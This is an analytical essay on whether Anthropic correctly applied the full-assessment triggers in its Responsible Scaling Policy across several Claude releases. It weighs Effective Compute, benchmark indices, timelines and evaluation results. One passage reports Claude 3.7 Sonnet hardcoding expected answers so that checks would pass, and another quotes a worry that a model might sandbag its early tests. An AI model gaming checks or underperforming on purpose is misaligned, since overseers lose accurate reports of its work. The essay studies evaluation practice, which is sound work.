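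For a check on catastrophic risk, it seems sensible to let the model think for as long as a determined attacker would let it. Anthropic's footnote doesn't address thinking time, probably because Anthropic wrote it before releasing a model with extended thinking.

### Indices that combine many benchmarks

Researchers have tried to avoid the weaknesses of single benchmarks by combining many of them into one index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds such an index to track AI prices and gives three practical reasons for doing so: no benchmark covers every model, benchmarks saturate and drop out of use, and the defects of any single benchmark would carry over into the result.

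The best-known example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, Epoch uses item-response theory, a statistical method also used for exams, to jointly estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models. A model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one, and Epoch can compare two models even if they weren't tested on all the same benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

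Those numbers are arbitrary, and a point on the index is not an amount of compute. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), not tying the index to an outside quantity lets Epoch include many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. To apply the fourfold criterion, someone would still have to find out how many index points a doubling of compute adds.

A very rough conversion is possible. Epoch AI's *frontier ai capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024. Anthropic estimates that Effective Compute grew 35x a year over roughly the same period, which is about 5.1 doublings a year. That implies about 1.6 points per doubling, so a fourfold gain, or two doublings, would be about 3 points. After April 2024, the pace rose to about 15 points a year. If Effective Compute kept growing at 35x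 a year, a fourfold gain would then be about 6 points. If it grew faster, and that caused the acceleration, a fourfold gain could still be about 3 points.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, combines Epoch's compute estimates with a different index. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 60-fold each year. Anthropic's policy implies about 8.4-fold a year from better algorithms and post-training combined (2.8 × 3). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because catching up to a level already reached may be easier than advancing the frontier. Still, a sevenfold difference is a good reason not to treat any conversion between an index and compute as settled.

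An index also needs error bars if a few points decide the outcome. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The method doesn't resolve a more basic objection. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. If so, three points near the top of an index may not represent the same improvement as three points lower down. Converting the index into compute would express the gain in a familiar unit, but the underlying scale would be just as uneven.

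### Two readings of the criterion

Even with perfect measurements, Anthropic and an outside reader could get different answers, because the policy doesn't make clear which gains count.

On the broad reading, any gain on the automated tests counts, whether it comes from the initial training or from something Anthropic did later. The main text of the criterion supports this, since the test is whether "the model" is notably more performant, with no cause excluded. The preliminary assessment also covers existing models, whose pretraining is over. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule too, because an attacker doesn't care which stage of training made a model useful. More general definitions of effective compute are similarly open. For example, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes one from Epoch researchers based on the increase in scale needed to match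 a model's performance without the innovation.

On the narrow reading, the only gains that count come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns by predicting text. The footnote defines the gain as a performance improvement "from a pretrained model", and Anthropic planned to track it "during pretraining". The policy also uses the metric this way when a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready. Anthropic must then monitor any new model during pretraining and pause if its Effective Compute reaches the first model's. The strongest evidence is that the six-month criterion covers finetuning and elicitation separately, and Anthropic describes folding them into an overall metric as ongoing research, so Effective Compute as Anthropic then understood it apparently didn't cover them fully.

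The narrow reading follows the footnote's wording more closely, but it could leave out most of what an incremental release adds. If a company improves an existing pretrained model only through post-training, the gain under the narrow reading is about 1x, however much its test scores rise. Only the six-month criterion could then trigger an assessment, unless the RSO ordered one.

Later data suggest that this gap can be large. Developers usually track pretraining through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and they can calculate a compute factor from it. In Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for instance, an algorithm counts as a 2x gain if it achieves the same loss with half the compute. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss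 but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 even scored lower than o3, at 137, despite having a clearly better loss, according to a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a pretraining metric misses. He used release dates and the perplexity (another way of expressing loss) of the underlying pretrained models to model the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. With perplexity held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov wasn't sure the result would carry over to closed models such as Claude.

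This question became important again in late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick for AI companies in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026), the RSO from October 2024, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. His objection to Pachocki's proposal also applies to the fourfold criterion on its narrow reading.

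Anthropic could reasonably have chosen either reading, since the footnote allowed it to explore different methods and to replace the metric with another "in a similar spirit". A statement that a model gained less than 4x is therefore hard to check without knowing which tests Anthropic used, how it weighted them, what slope it assumed and whether it compared the finished models or the pretrained ones.

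## Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new): tested widely, but said not to trigger the full protocol

In June 2024, four months before it released this model, Anthropic made a similar decision about the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and explained it better. That decision is the best guide to what the company probably meant in October.

### The June 2024 precedent

The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on June 20, 2024. It beat Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model, in science, mathematics and coding. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, it still fell short of the 4x gain in effective compute at which the company would run its "full evaluation protocol", which it had previously run on Opus.

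Anthropic tested the new model anyway. The company thought it still had a lot to learn about how and how often to run such tests, and it had promised the White House, the G7 and the AI summit in Seoul to do targeted testing before any major release.

Staff tested what the model knew about CBRN weapons and how much it helped non-experts with related tasks. They also gave it programming problems and hacking puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. They set a warning score for each area in advance. If the model exceeded one, the RSO, the evaluation leads and outside experts would meet to decide whether it needed more tests or stronger protections. The model exceeded none of these scores. Staff also tried to estimate how it would have done without the training that makes it refuse, though Anthropic conceded that the results might still be too low.

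Outsiders can assess this account because it names the criterion, the baseline and the result, but it omits the timing. The first version of the policy, then in force, also set a three-month interval for testing, and Opus and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet were released 108 days apart. The company's claim that its June tests went beyond what the policy formally required was therefore true of the 4x rule but doubtful for the policy as a whole.

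The June release also shows that Effective Compute and benchmark scores can give different estimates of a model's gain. The new model scored 9 points higher than Opus on GPQA Diamond. At Epoch AI's slope of about 3.6 points per doubling of compute, that corresponds to about 5.7x more compute, yet Anthropic put the gain below 4x. Anthropic may have tracked Effective Compute by the model's loss on a test set, the example given in the first version of its policy. Loss misses much of what post-training adds, which could explain the difference.

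### Two statements in one addendum

In the October addendum, Anthropic wrote that it had conducted "comprehensive safety evaluations" on the upgraded Sonnet before release, as part of the RSP. On the next page, it wrote that the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in the RSP, but that it remained committed to regularly testing all frontier models.

Both statements can be true. But the policy also calls the full assessment "comprehensive", so one reader could conclude from the first statement that Anthropic had done that assessment, and another could conclude from the second that it hadn't.

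The second statement seems to be carried over from June. "Evaluation Protocol" is a section heading in the first version of the policy, but the phrase doesn't appear in the October 2024 version, which the addendum cites. In June, Anthropic wrote nearly the same sentence but included the 4x threshold, and the next sentence named Opus. In October, it kept the phrase but left out the threshold and the mention of Opus. It didn't name either criterion, identify a baseline or give a figure for Effective Compute.

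If staff adapted the June text, they may have meant only that the gain was below 4x. In that case, the statement doesn't address the six-month criterion.

### What Anthropic and the outside testers did

The October tests covered the same areas as in June:

- For CBRN weapons, staff ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much it improved the work of non-experts. They also set new baselines for comparison and questioned the model by hand.
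- For cyberattacks, they used a range of capture-the-flag challenges, including cryptography, web and network security, and taking programs apart to find out how they work.
- For autonomy, they gave the model software engineering tasks, such as submitting a code change that passes a set of tests. They treated this skill as an early sign of more worrying abilities.

Anthropic said it had improved its threat models and used stronger elicitation than for previous releases. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute jointly tested the model before deployment, and METR assessed it independently. In June, the UK institute had tested a near-final model and shared its results with its US counterpart, while METR had done only an initial exploration. The October addendum names all three organisations but includes none of their findings.

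Anthropic found that the model had "stronger capabilities across all domains". Its knowledge of CBRN subjects had improved, and it did better on tests of the related skills. It also solved more of certain types of hacking challenge and was better at software engineering. Anthropic judged that none of this called for ASL-3 safeguards.

The upgraded Sonnet moved closer to the thresholds in every area, but Anthropic gave no scores or warning levels for these tests, so readers can't tell how close it came. The company had been far more open about Opus. Its original model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), gives the warning level for autonomy as passing at least half of five tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass. Opus failed at least three of the five. For biology, one warning sign was non-experts answering questions about bioweapons more than 25% more accurately with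 the model than with Google alone. Opus gave them only a minor improvement.

The addendum also covers testing for more ordinary misuse, across fourteen policy areas and six languages. This testing matters for users but has little bearing on the RSP.

### Computer use

Computer use was a new kind of ability, so Anthropic had to consider whether its existing tests would catch the dangers. It concluded that they would "at this level of capability" and published what it called some of its preliminary reasoning.

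On CBRN weapons, Anthropic argued that operating a computer adds little to extreme risk unless the model also does well on tests of knowledge and skill, which the company was already running. On autonomy, it argued that the important skill is software engineering, which doesn't depend on working through screenshots because a model that writes code can use text commands.

The company thought computer use added little to what existing tools could already do in cyberattacks. It accepted that novices might get the model to run attack scripts for them through a graphical interface, but believed that people who needed this much automation would probably lack the other knowledge required to pose an extreme threat.

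The arguments about CBRN weapons and autonomy are convincing because they rely on tests that Anthropic did run. The argument about cyberattacks is weaker because it assumes that the novice's ignorance remains an obstacle. The model could supply some of the missing knowledge as well as operate the computer, and Anthropic had just found that it was better at hacking challenges. The conclusion was still reasonable for a model that failed about 85% of the tasks on OSWorld.

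That failure rate depended on how Anthropic ran the test, though. Without retraining the model, staff raised its success rate from 14.9% to 22% by improving the prompt and allowing it 50 steps instead of 15.

Anthropic's red-teamers also looked for less extreme abuses of computer use. They listed creating accounts in bulk, spreading content at scale, getting around age checks and filling in forms abusively. They judged none of these imminent, and the company built classifiers to detect misuse.

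### How large was the gain?

Anthropic published scores for Claude 3 Opus, the original Sonnet and the upgrade on the same tests. The last two columns below give the figures for the break-even check. If scores on a test rise with each doubling of compute by fewer points than the figure shown, the gain is larger than 4x.

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Break-even against original Sonnet | Break-even against Opus |
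|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Internal agentic coding | 38% | 64% | 78% | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 78.3% | 3.6 | 9.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the upgrade gained 15.6 points over the original Sonnet, so the break-even slope is 7.8 points per doubling of compute. If each doubling added 10 points on this test, the upgrade would be equivalent to about 2.9x the compute. If each added 5 points, it would be equivalent to about 8.7x. Anthropic has not given the slope for its own models, and either value is conceivable, so the coding scores can't show whether the upgrade reached the 4x threshold.

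Epoch's rough slope for GPQA Diamond is 3.6 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, the 5.6-point gain over the original Sonnet equals about a 2.9x increase in compute, which supports Anthropic's claim that the new model did not trigger the full protocol.

The comparison with Opus gives very different results, starting with a gain of 14.6 points on GPQA Diamond, which corresponds to about 17x as much compute at the same slope. The gain on the internal coding test corresponds to less than 4x only if each doubling of compute adds more than 20 points. At that rate, 32 times as much compute would take a model from 0% to 100%.

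The 17x figure is somewhat doubtful, because the same slope gave 5.7x for the original Sonnet, which Anthropic had put below 4x in June. The June finding allows another check that doesn't use the slope and assumes only that each doubling adds a constant number of points on a given test. On GPQA Diamond, the upgrade's gain over Opus was 1.62 times the original Sonnet's (14.6 against 9.0 points), so it was worth 1.62 times as many doublings. The upgrade therefore stays under two doublings, or 4x, only if the original Sonnet gained less than 1.23 doublings, or about 2.35x. The same calculation gives limits of about 2.5x on the internal coding test and 1.8x on SWE-bench Verified.

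So if benchmark gains count, the June finding applies to the October release only if the June figure was well below 4x. Anthropic didn't publish that figure.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the small model covered by the same addendum, shows how much the choice of test matters. It scored 40.6% on SWE-bench Verified, above the original Sonnet, but 41.6% on GPQA Diamond, nearly 18 points below it. Haiku would rank above the original Sonnet in Effective Compute if judged by coding, but far below it if judged by science.

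All of this assumes that gains from post-training count. On the narrow reading of the criterion, only pretraining counts, which makes Anthropic's position much stronger. Anthropic gives both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, while Haiku's is July 2024. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the upgrade used the same pretrained model as the original. If it did, then on this reading the upgrade's gain over the original was about 1x, and its gain over Opus was the same as in June, below 4x. The fourfold criterion would then not apply with either model as the baseline.

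That leaves the six-month criterion. Anthropic called the upgrade's gains in risk-relevant areas "consistent with improvements in training and elicitation techniques", the kind of improvements it had written that criterion to cover.

### Counting the months

Applying the six-month criterion mainly requires knowing when Anthropic finished assessing the baseline model. If that was Opus, the evidence points to early March 2024. Anthropic ran its catastrophic-risk tests in several rounds, including on a version very close to the one it released, and reported the results in the model card for the Claude 3 family, which it announced that month. The tests were therefore over by the time Opus came out on March 4.

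Anthropic also published a longer evaluation report on Opus in May, and linked to it in a May 20 post about the policy. The company had promised to continue testing Opus and may have run more tests in the meantime, but neither the card nor the post describes any.

| Starting point | Date | Days to October 22, 2024 | Six months passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3 Opus, with its tests complete | March 4 | 232 | Yes |
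| Opus evaluation report online | May 20 at the latest | At least 155 | No |
| Release of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20 | 124 | No |

If less than six months had passed at release, the baseline's assessment must have ended after April 22. April 22 was seven weeks after Anthropic released Opus.

Anthropic admitted finishing one model's evaluations three days late but didn't name the model. If it meant the June tests, and these were complete when the original Sonnet came out on June 20, then the three-month interval began by March 17, which also points to early March for Opus.

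An earlier end date doesn't help Anthropic either. Six months from March 4 ended on September 4, but the new policy took effect on October 15, 225 days after March 4, so any preliminary assessment under that policy came too late. If Anthropic had checked the model before September 4, the old policy would have applied, with its shorter interval of three months.

The upgraded Sonnet met the six-month criterion by 48 days if Opus is the baseline. Counting from the May report gives less than six months, but that starts the count about eleven weeks after Anthropic released Opus, the model it had tested.

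### Could the statement still be right?

Anthropic hasn't published a defence of the October statement, but there are a few it could offer.

**The June tests may have counted as a comprehensive assessment.** If so, the original Sonnet was the baseline, only about four months had passed, and the new model could much more easily stay below the fourfold criterion. Anthropic's statements on the day the new policy took effect give this view some support. It directed readers to overviews of its "past capability assessments" for both Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without ranking one above the other. It also mentioned an internal Capability Report on its most recent evaluations, the type of document that follows a comprehensive assessment. Its announcement that day added that its methods had still shown its models to be "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

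But in June the company wrote that it had run those tests even though the model had not reached the threshold for the full protocol. It would now have to argue that they amounted to a comprehensive assessment after all. The elicitation gaps it admitted in its most recent evaluations weaken that argument. It is also uncertain whether those evaluations were the June tests. On a three-month schedule, another round was due by September, and that round may have been the testing of the upgraded Sonnet itself.

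This probably best explains how Anthropic's staff were counting. The company had been testing its leading model every few months, and someone there could easily have regarded the June tests as the last full round.

**The October tests were a comprehensive assessment.** Then it hardly matters whether the policy required one, because Anthropic had done it. The addendum can be compared with the policy's four requirements:

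| Requirement | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|
| Threat models | Improved threat models and a review of computer use, but no argument that it had covered every substantial threat |
| Evaluations | Tests in three areas and work by outside testers, but no scores and no explanation of the results |
| Elicitation | Stronger methods than before, but nothing on finetuning or on versions without refusal training |
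| Forecasts | None |

Anthropic also didn't mention a Capability Report on this model or a decision by the chief executive and the RSO. A short addendum may omit completed work, so these gaps don't prove that the assessment was incomplete. But if staff had finished a comprehensive assessment, it was odd to publish a sentence that most readers would take to mean the opposite. Whether they finished one also affects the next release, because a comprehensive assessment in October would make this model the baseline for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

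**The policy was only a week old when the model was released.** Anthropic must have planned the release, and probably did most of the testing, under the first version, so it's hard to blame staff for not reorganising everything in time. However, Anthropic gave the new policy an effective date and no transition period, and cited that policy in the addendum.

The policy sets a target of about a month for finishing an assessment, so if the upgrade met the six-month criterion on October 15, Anthropic could have aimed to finish by mid-November, after the release. This would have been a decent reason to write that the assessment was still under way, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing had triggered one.

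A more literal version of this defence is that no model had undergone a "comprehensive assessment" by October 15, because Anthropic had only just introduced the term. On this reading, the trigger had no baseline, and the rule would have been suspended until Anthropic chose to carry out a first comprehensive assessment, which can't be what it intended. The closest equivalent under the old policy was the last full run of the evaluation protocol, and Opus was the only model Anthropic had publicly identified with such a run.

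### Was a full assessment required, done and explained?

The full protocol was probably required because of the time that had passed. This assumes that Opus is the baseline, as Anthropic treated it in June, and that the time is counted from the end of testing. The fourfold criterion adds little, since the result depends on how Effective Compute is interpreted, which Anthropic never settled. The main doubt is whether the June tests counted. If the RSO privately decided that they did, it would be difficult to call that a violation.

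Public evidence indicates that Anthropic did part of what the full protocol requires. It tested the model in three areas, and three outside organisations also examined it. If the company did misapply its trigger, the practical consequences were therefore much smaller than if it had released the model untested. It remains unknown whether anyone made the forecasts, wrote the Capability Report and sent it to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release.

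Anthropic stated its conclusion but did not explain it or give the facts needed to check it. One more sentence giving the baseline model, the date its assessment ended and the estimated gain in Effective Compute would have been enough.

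## Claude 3.7 Sonnet: a full assessment without a stated trigger

Anthropic published far more about Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it had about the October release. The 43-page system card gives most of the scores and traces the decision from the first internal report to the chief executive. Anthropic did not explain why the policy called for a full assessment, so readers have to infer the reason from the dates and results.

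### Six snapshots and two teams

In what it called a new approach, Anthropic ran its tests throughout the model's training. Staff wanted to see how dangerous abilities developed, and they needed time to adapt the tests to extended thinking. They tested six snapshots, or saved versions of the model:

- an early one with minimal finetuning
- two "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes Claude refuse dangerous requests
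- two release candidates
- the final model

Some snapshots did better on CBRN tests and others on hacking or autonomy. For the internal Capability Report, staff used the highest score any snapshot achieved. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores, so the people making the decision may have seen higher figures than the public did.

Instead of repeating the human trials on the final model, Anthropic checked that its automated scores fell within the range of the snapshot that participants had used. This saved a lot of labour, but it made the human results depend on automated tests, some of which were no longer very informative about biological risk.

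The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote the Capability Report, and the Alignment Stress Testing team critiqued it independently. This normally takes one round, but the first results were complicated enough that the teams went through several, challenging each other's assumptions each time. The US and UK government AI institutes also tested the model before release, and Anthropic sent the report to them and to METR for comment. The RSO and the chief executive then settled on ASL-2.

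In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the safety work "world-class" and hoped other companies would also test several snapshots of a model and use the highest score. He wrote that Anthropic did this "as per the RSP", but the policy requires neither practice. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who welcomed the continuous testing. Yudkowsky worried that a company might test an AI only once it was already very capable, when it could deliberately do badly on its first tests.

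### Was the assessment comprehensive?

Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost certainly a full one. Anthropic set out its threat models for all three areas, published scores with explanations, and followed the policy's steps for reporting and deciding. Its elicitation had also improved. In the CBRN tests, staff used the basic techniques that some of the 2024 evaluations had lacked, along with helpful-only models, software tools and prompts that they revised after studying failures.

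The coverage of CBRN weapons was uneven. Anthropic tested biological risks directly but ran no specific tests for chemical weapons and relied instead on analysis by the US and UK institutes. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency assessed nuclear and radiological risks and shared only high-level results with the company.

Forecasts are the weakest part of the public record. Anthropic made a prediction about its next model but published no estimate of how much better Claude 3.7 Sonnet might do on the same tests as elicitation improved. The internal report may contain one. The evidence is still strong enough to treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new baseline from February 2025, whichever model was the baseline before.

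### No trigger in the system card

The phrases "notably more capable" and "Effective Compute" do not appear in the card, nor does the six-month criterion or the name of a baseline model. The term "4x" appears only in connection with a test in which an expert's version of a training program ran about four times as fast as the version the model had to improve.

In the section on its release decision, Anthropic wrote that its policy "requires comprehensive safety evaluations prior to releasing frontier models" in three areas: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. This is broader than the policy itself, which requires a comprehensive assessment when the trigger is met or the RSO decides one is needed, rather than before every release, and allows testing for cyberattacks after deployment.

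Taken literally, the broader version would have required full assessments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which Anthropic said had not triggered the full protocol, and of Claude Opus 4.1, which received lighter testing. It is better read as a loose summary for a general audience. But someone who relied on the card alone would think that every frontier release needs a full assessment and wouldn't know to ask about a trigger.

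The card's reference list dates the policy to September 2023. That version required tests every three months, so they would have been due, as more than three months had passed since the October release. However, the card contains terms that Anthropic introduced in its October 2024 policy, including "Capability Report", so the old date is probably a leftover.

Anthropic didn't clear this up later. The company's policy updates page has no entry explaining the assessment.

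### Three possible baselines

Three models could be the starting point for the six-month criterion. The dates below are release dates, because Anthropic hasn't published the exact dates it finished testing.

| Possible baseline | Release date | Days to February 24, 2025 | Six months passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 357 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 249 | Yes |
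| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 22, 2024 | 125 | No |

If less than six months had passed, Anthropic must have finished assessing the baseline after August 24, 2024. That rules out Opus and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving either the October model or a round of tests in September that Anthropic never described.

Anthropic's October statement suggests that the baseline was an older model. If the upgraded Sonnet did not trigger the full protocol and Anthropic didn't run it, the last comprehensive assessment was of Opus, or at the latest of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In that case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the six-month threshold by at least two months, and the policy required the full assessment that Anthropic ran.

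Alternatively, the October tests may have been a comprehensive assessment. Some evidence for this is that Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October model on most of its tests, including the expensive human trials, so it must have run many of the same tests on both. But it may have run them on the older model only later, for comparison. Comparing a new model with the previous one is natural and doesn't make the previous model the policy's baseline.

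If the October model was the baseline, the six months would not have ended until April 22, 2025, eight weeks after the release. Only a fourfold gain or an order from the RSO could then have required the assessment.

The six-month criterion is the most likely reason for the full assessment. It follows from Anthropic's account of October and doesn't depend on any measurement of the new model.

### How much better was the new model?

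The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) was modest on most of the tests for which Anthropic published a comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hacking challenges | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 | None |
| Medium hacking challenges | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 | Success in three categories, including attacks on networks and remote servers |
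| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | Similar | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Human planning trials, score with the model relative to without | Comparable | About 2.1x | Acceptable up to 2.8x, significant added risk from 5x |
| Long virology tasks | Not given | 69.7% | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% indicates it |
| Hard software tasks | Not given | 23% | 50% |

The new model solved four more of the 36 hacking challenges than its predecessor. Anthropic counted most challenges as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so the scores measure what it could occasionally do. On Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, it solved 15 of 34, compared with 14 for its predecessor.

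The 2.1x figure compares the scores of people who had the model with those of people who didn't. Unlike the fourfold criterion, it does not measure Effective Compute. Participants from the company Sepal AI averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it. Anthropic had also decided in advance that an average of 80% among people using the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities.

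The single figure overstates how certain the margin is. Anthropic reported the Sepal group's result with the model as 50% ± 21% but did not define the range. If the range is the uncertainty of the average, its top end is about 3.0 times the average without the model (71 ÷ 24), which exceeds 2.8x. If it is the spread between participants, the uncertainty of the average is smaller than ±21 percentage points.

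The software result is clearer. The model solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 problems, each of which would take an engineer more than an hour. Many of these problems may have been easier than the policy's checkpoint requires, since the checkpoint concerns tasks of two to eight hours, and the model still failed most of them. It came closer on a task about removing near-duplicate entries from a file, where it succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts, against Anthropic's threshold of 20%, or six successes.

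One coding run shows that these results can depend heavily on what the testers count. The model made a training program seven times as fast, well beyond the expert's 4x. It then tried further changes, broke the program, and wrote in the expected answers so that the checks would pass. The final version was slower than the original. Anthropic plotted the best speed reached during each run, so this one counted as a 7x success, though it would have been a failure if graded on the finished code. Anyone designing an automated measure of a model's gain has to make such choices too.

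### Extended thinking and the fourfold criterion

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model explicitly trained to use more computing power while answering, as *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* notes. Its Effective Compute factor therefore depends on how long the tester lets it think.

The amount of computation used for each answer varied widely. According to Amazon, which offered the model through its cloud service, it could produce responses of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), 15 times as long as its predecessor's. Mowshowitz quoted one user who found that it thought for only about five seconds on average. Another user solved a very difficult programming problem by letting it think for 55,000 to 60,000 tokens. For some launch benchmarks, Anthropic had the model generate 256 answers and used a scoring model to choose the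 best.

The measured gain from extended thinking also depends on the subject. Graders of the bioweapons questions thought that extended thinking often didn't improve the answers. Anthropic found that longer thinking helped with only one of four sets of laboratory questions, which tested finding errors in research procedures. A fourfold measure based on mathematics or coding could therefore show a large gain even if one based on biology showed almost none. Epoch AI's estimate of this model's gain from reasoning is too uncertain to settle the matter.

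The published cost figures suggest that the increase in raw training compute was smaller. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. If "a few" means between two and five, the new model cost at most 2.5 times as much as the old one. But the price of computing may have fallen in the meantime, and Effective Compute also includes gains from better methods.

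The two models may not have shared the same pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge extends to October 2024, six months beyond its predecessor's, so Anthropic must have trained it on newer data, but it is unknown how much of that training was new pretraining. With the October model as the baseline, the fourfold criterion might have applied on a broad reading that counts all gains, but probably didn't if only raw compute counts.

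The order of events suggests that the 4x threshold was not the reason for the full assessment. Anthropic began testing on an early snapshot, before anyone could measure the finished model. It had probably decided on a full assessment by then, either because the six months had passed or because the RSO wanted one. A new kind of reasoning would have given the RSO a good reason to request it.

### The warning about ASL-3

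Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. It also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and said it was speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring.

These statements are compatible because the first covers this model and any improvements that outsiders could easily make to it, while the second concerns a new model that Anthropic would assess separately. Both the statements and the test results suggest that the margin was getting thin. The long virology tasks could neither rule ASL-3 in nor out. On another virology test, which included images, both this model and its predecessor had already passed the human baseline. Anthropic could also no longer use the laboratory questions to rule anything out, because the model scored too high on them.

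The case for ASL-2 therefore relied heavily on the parts of the assessment that need people. Deloitte's experts found that the model still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt. In the planning trials, one Anthropic employee using the model scored 91%, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes. Automated tests alone would not have produced this evidence. This is a strong argument for a full assessment when a model is near a threshold, even if it is only slightly better than the last one.

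Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion. He thought the planning result was below the danger level, but "not by all that much", and he worried that participants had weaker supporting software than attackers would soon have. Anthropic pointed out that writing a plan is much easier than carrying out an attack, which also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. To be cautious, it had still applied limits derived from real-world risk to the written trials.

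Other readers also focused on the warning. Mowshowitz's post quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who drew attention to the "substantial probability". The policy analyst Dean Ball thought OpenAI's report on the o3-mini model contained basically the same warning, stated less openly. The researcher Luca Righetti praised both companies for publishing their results and preparing safeguards. No one whose reaction appears in the post asked which part of the policy had required the assessment.

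In February, Anthropic told the public that it might release a model under ASL-3 protections, and 87 days later it did so with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic might have been able to give the warning sooner. The October model did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the planning trials, on the bioweapons questions and on the virology questions with images. Anthropic found that the new model gave better advice on key steps and made fewer serious mistakes. But on several of the tests closest to the CBRN threshold, most of the rise in scores had already happened by October, and Anthropic published no scores for these tests at the time.

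## Claude Opus 4.1: an explicit finding that no full assessment was needed

At the start of the Claude Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic set out both criteria, named Claude Opus 4 as the baseline and found that the new model "does not meet either criterion". It concluded that the policy required no new tests, but it still ran some. Anthropic had published no such statement for the two earlier releases.

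The policy arguably didn't require Anthropic to publish this finding. Readers can check the half about elapsed time from the dates, but the half about Effective Compute is harder to check because Anthropic gave no figure for it.

### How Anthropic paraphrased the policy

The policy's 4x criterion applies to a model that is "notably more performant" on automated tests. In the addendum, Anthropic wrote "notably more capable" instead, which makes the definition circular, since a model is then notably more capable if it is notably more capable on certain tests. The slip has no practical effect because both versions go on to give the 4x figure, which is the actual standard.

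Anthropic also dropped the sentence explaining that it counts the six months in calendar time. Someone who read only the addendum might think an unusually fast team could fit "six months' worth" of finetuning into ten weeks. That isn't possible under the policy, which helps Anthropic here.

Anthropic's failure to mention the RSO is a slightly bigger problem. Anthropic concludes that a comprehensive assessment was "therefore not required" because the model met "neither criterion", but under the policy the RSO can order one even then. The conclusion only follows if he hadn't done so. Presumably he hadn't, since the company released the model without one, but readers don't learn whether he considered it. One sentence would have shown that someone senior had looked at the question.

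Still, the addendum's paraphrase is much better than the previous ones because it gives the correct, narrower rule. Eleven weeks earlier, the Claude 4 system card had repeated the loose claim from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that the policy requires comprehensive evaluations before Anthropic releases frontier models, and Anthropic didn't point out the difference when it published the addendum.

### Claude Opus 4 as the baseline

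Opus 4 is a solid baseline because Anthropic tested several snapshots of it, including versions without refusal training. The company sent the highest scores to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The US and UK government institutes also tested the model.

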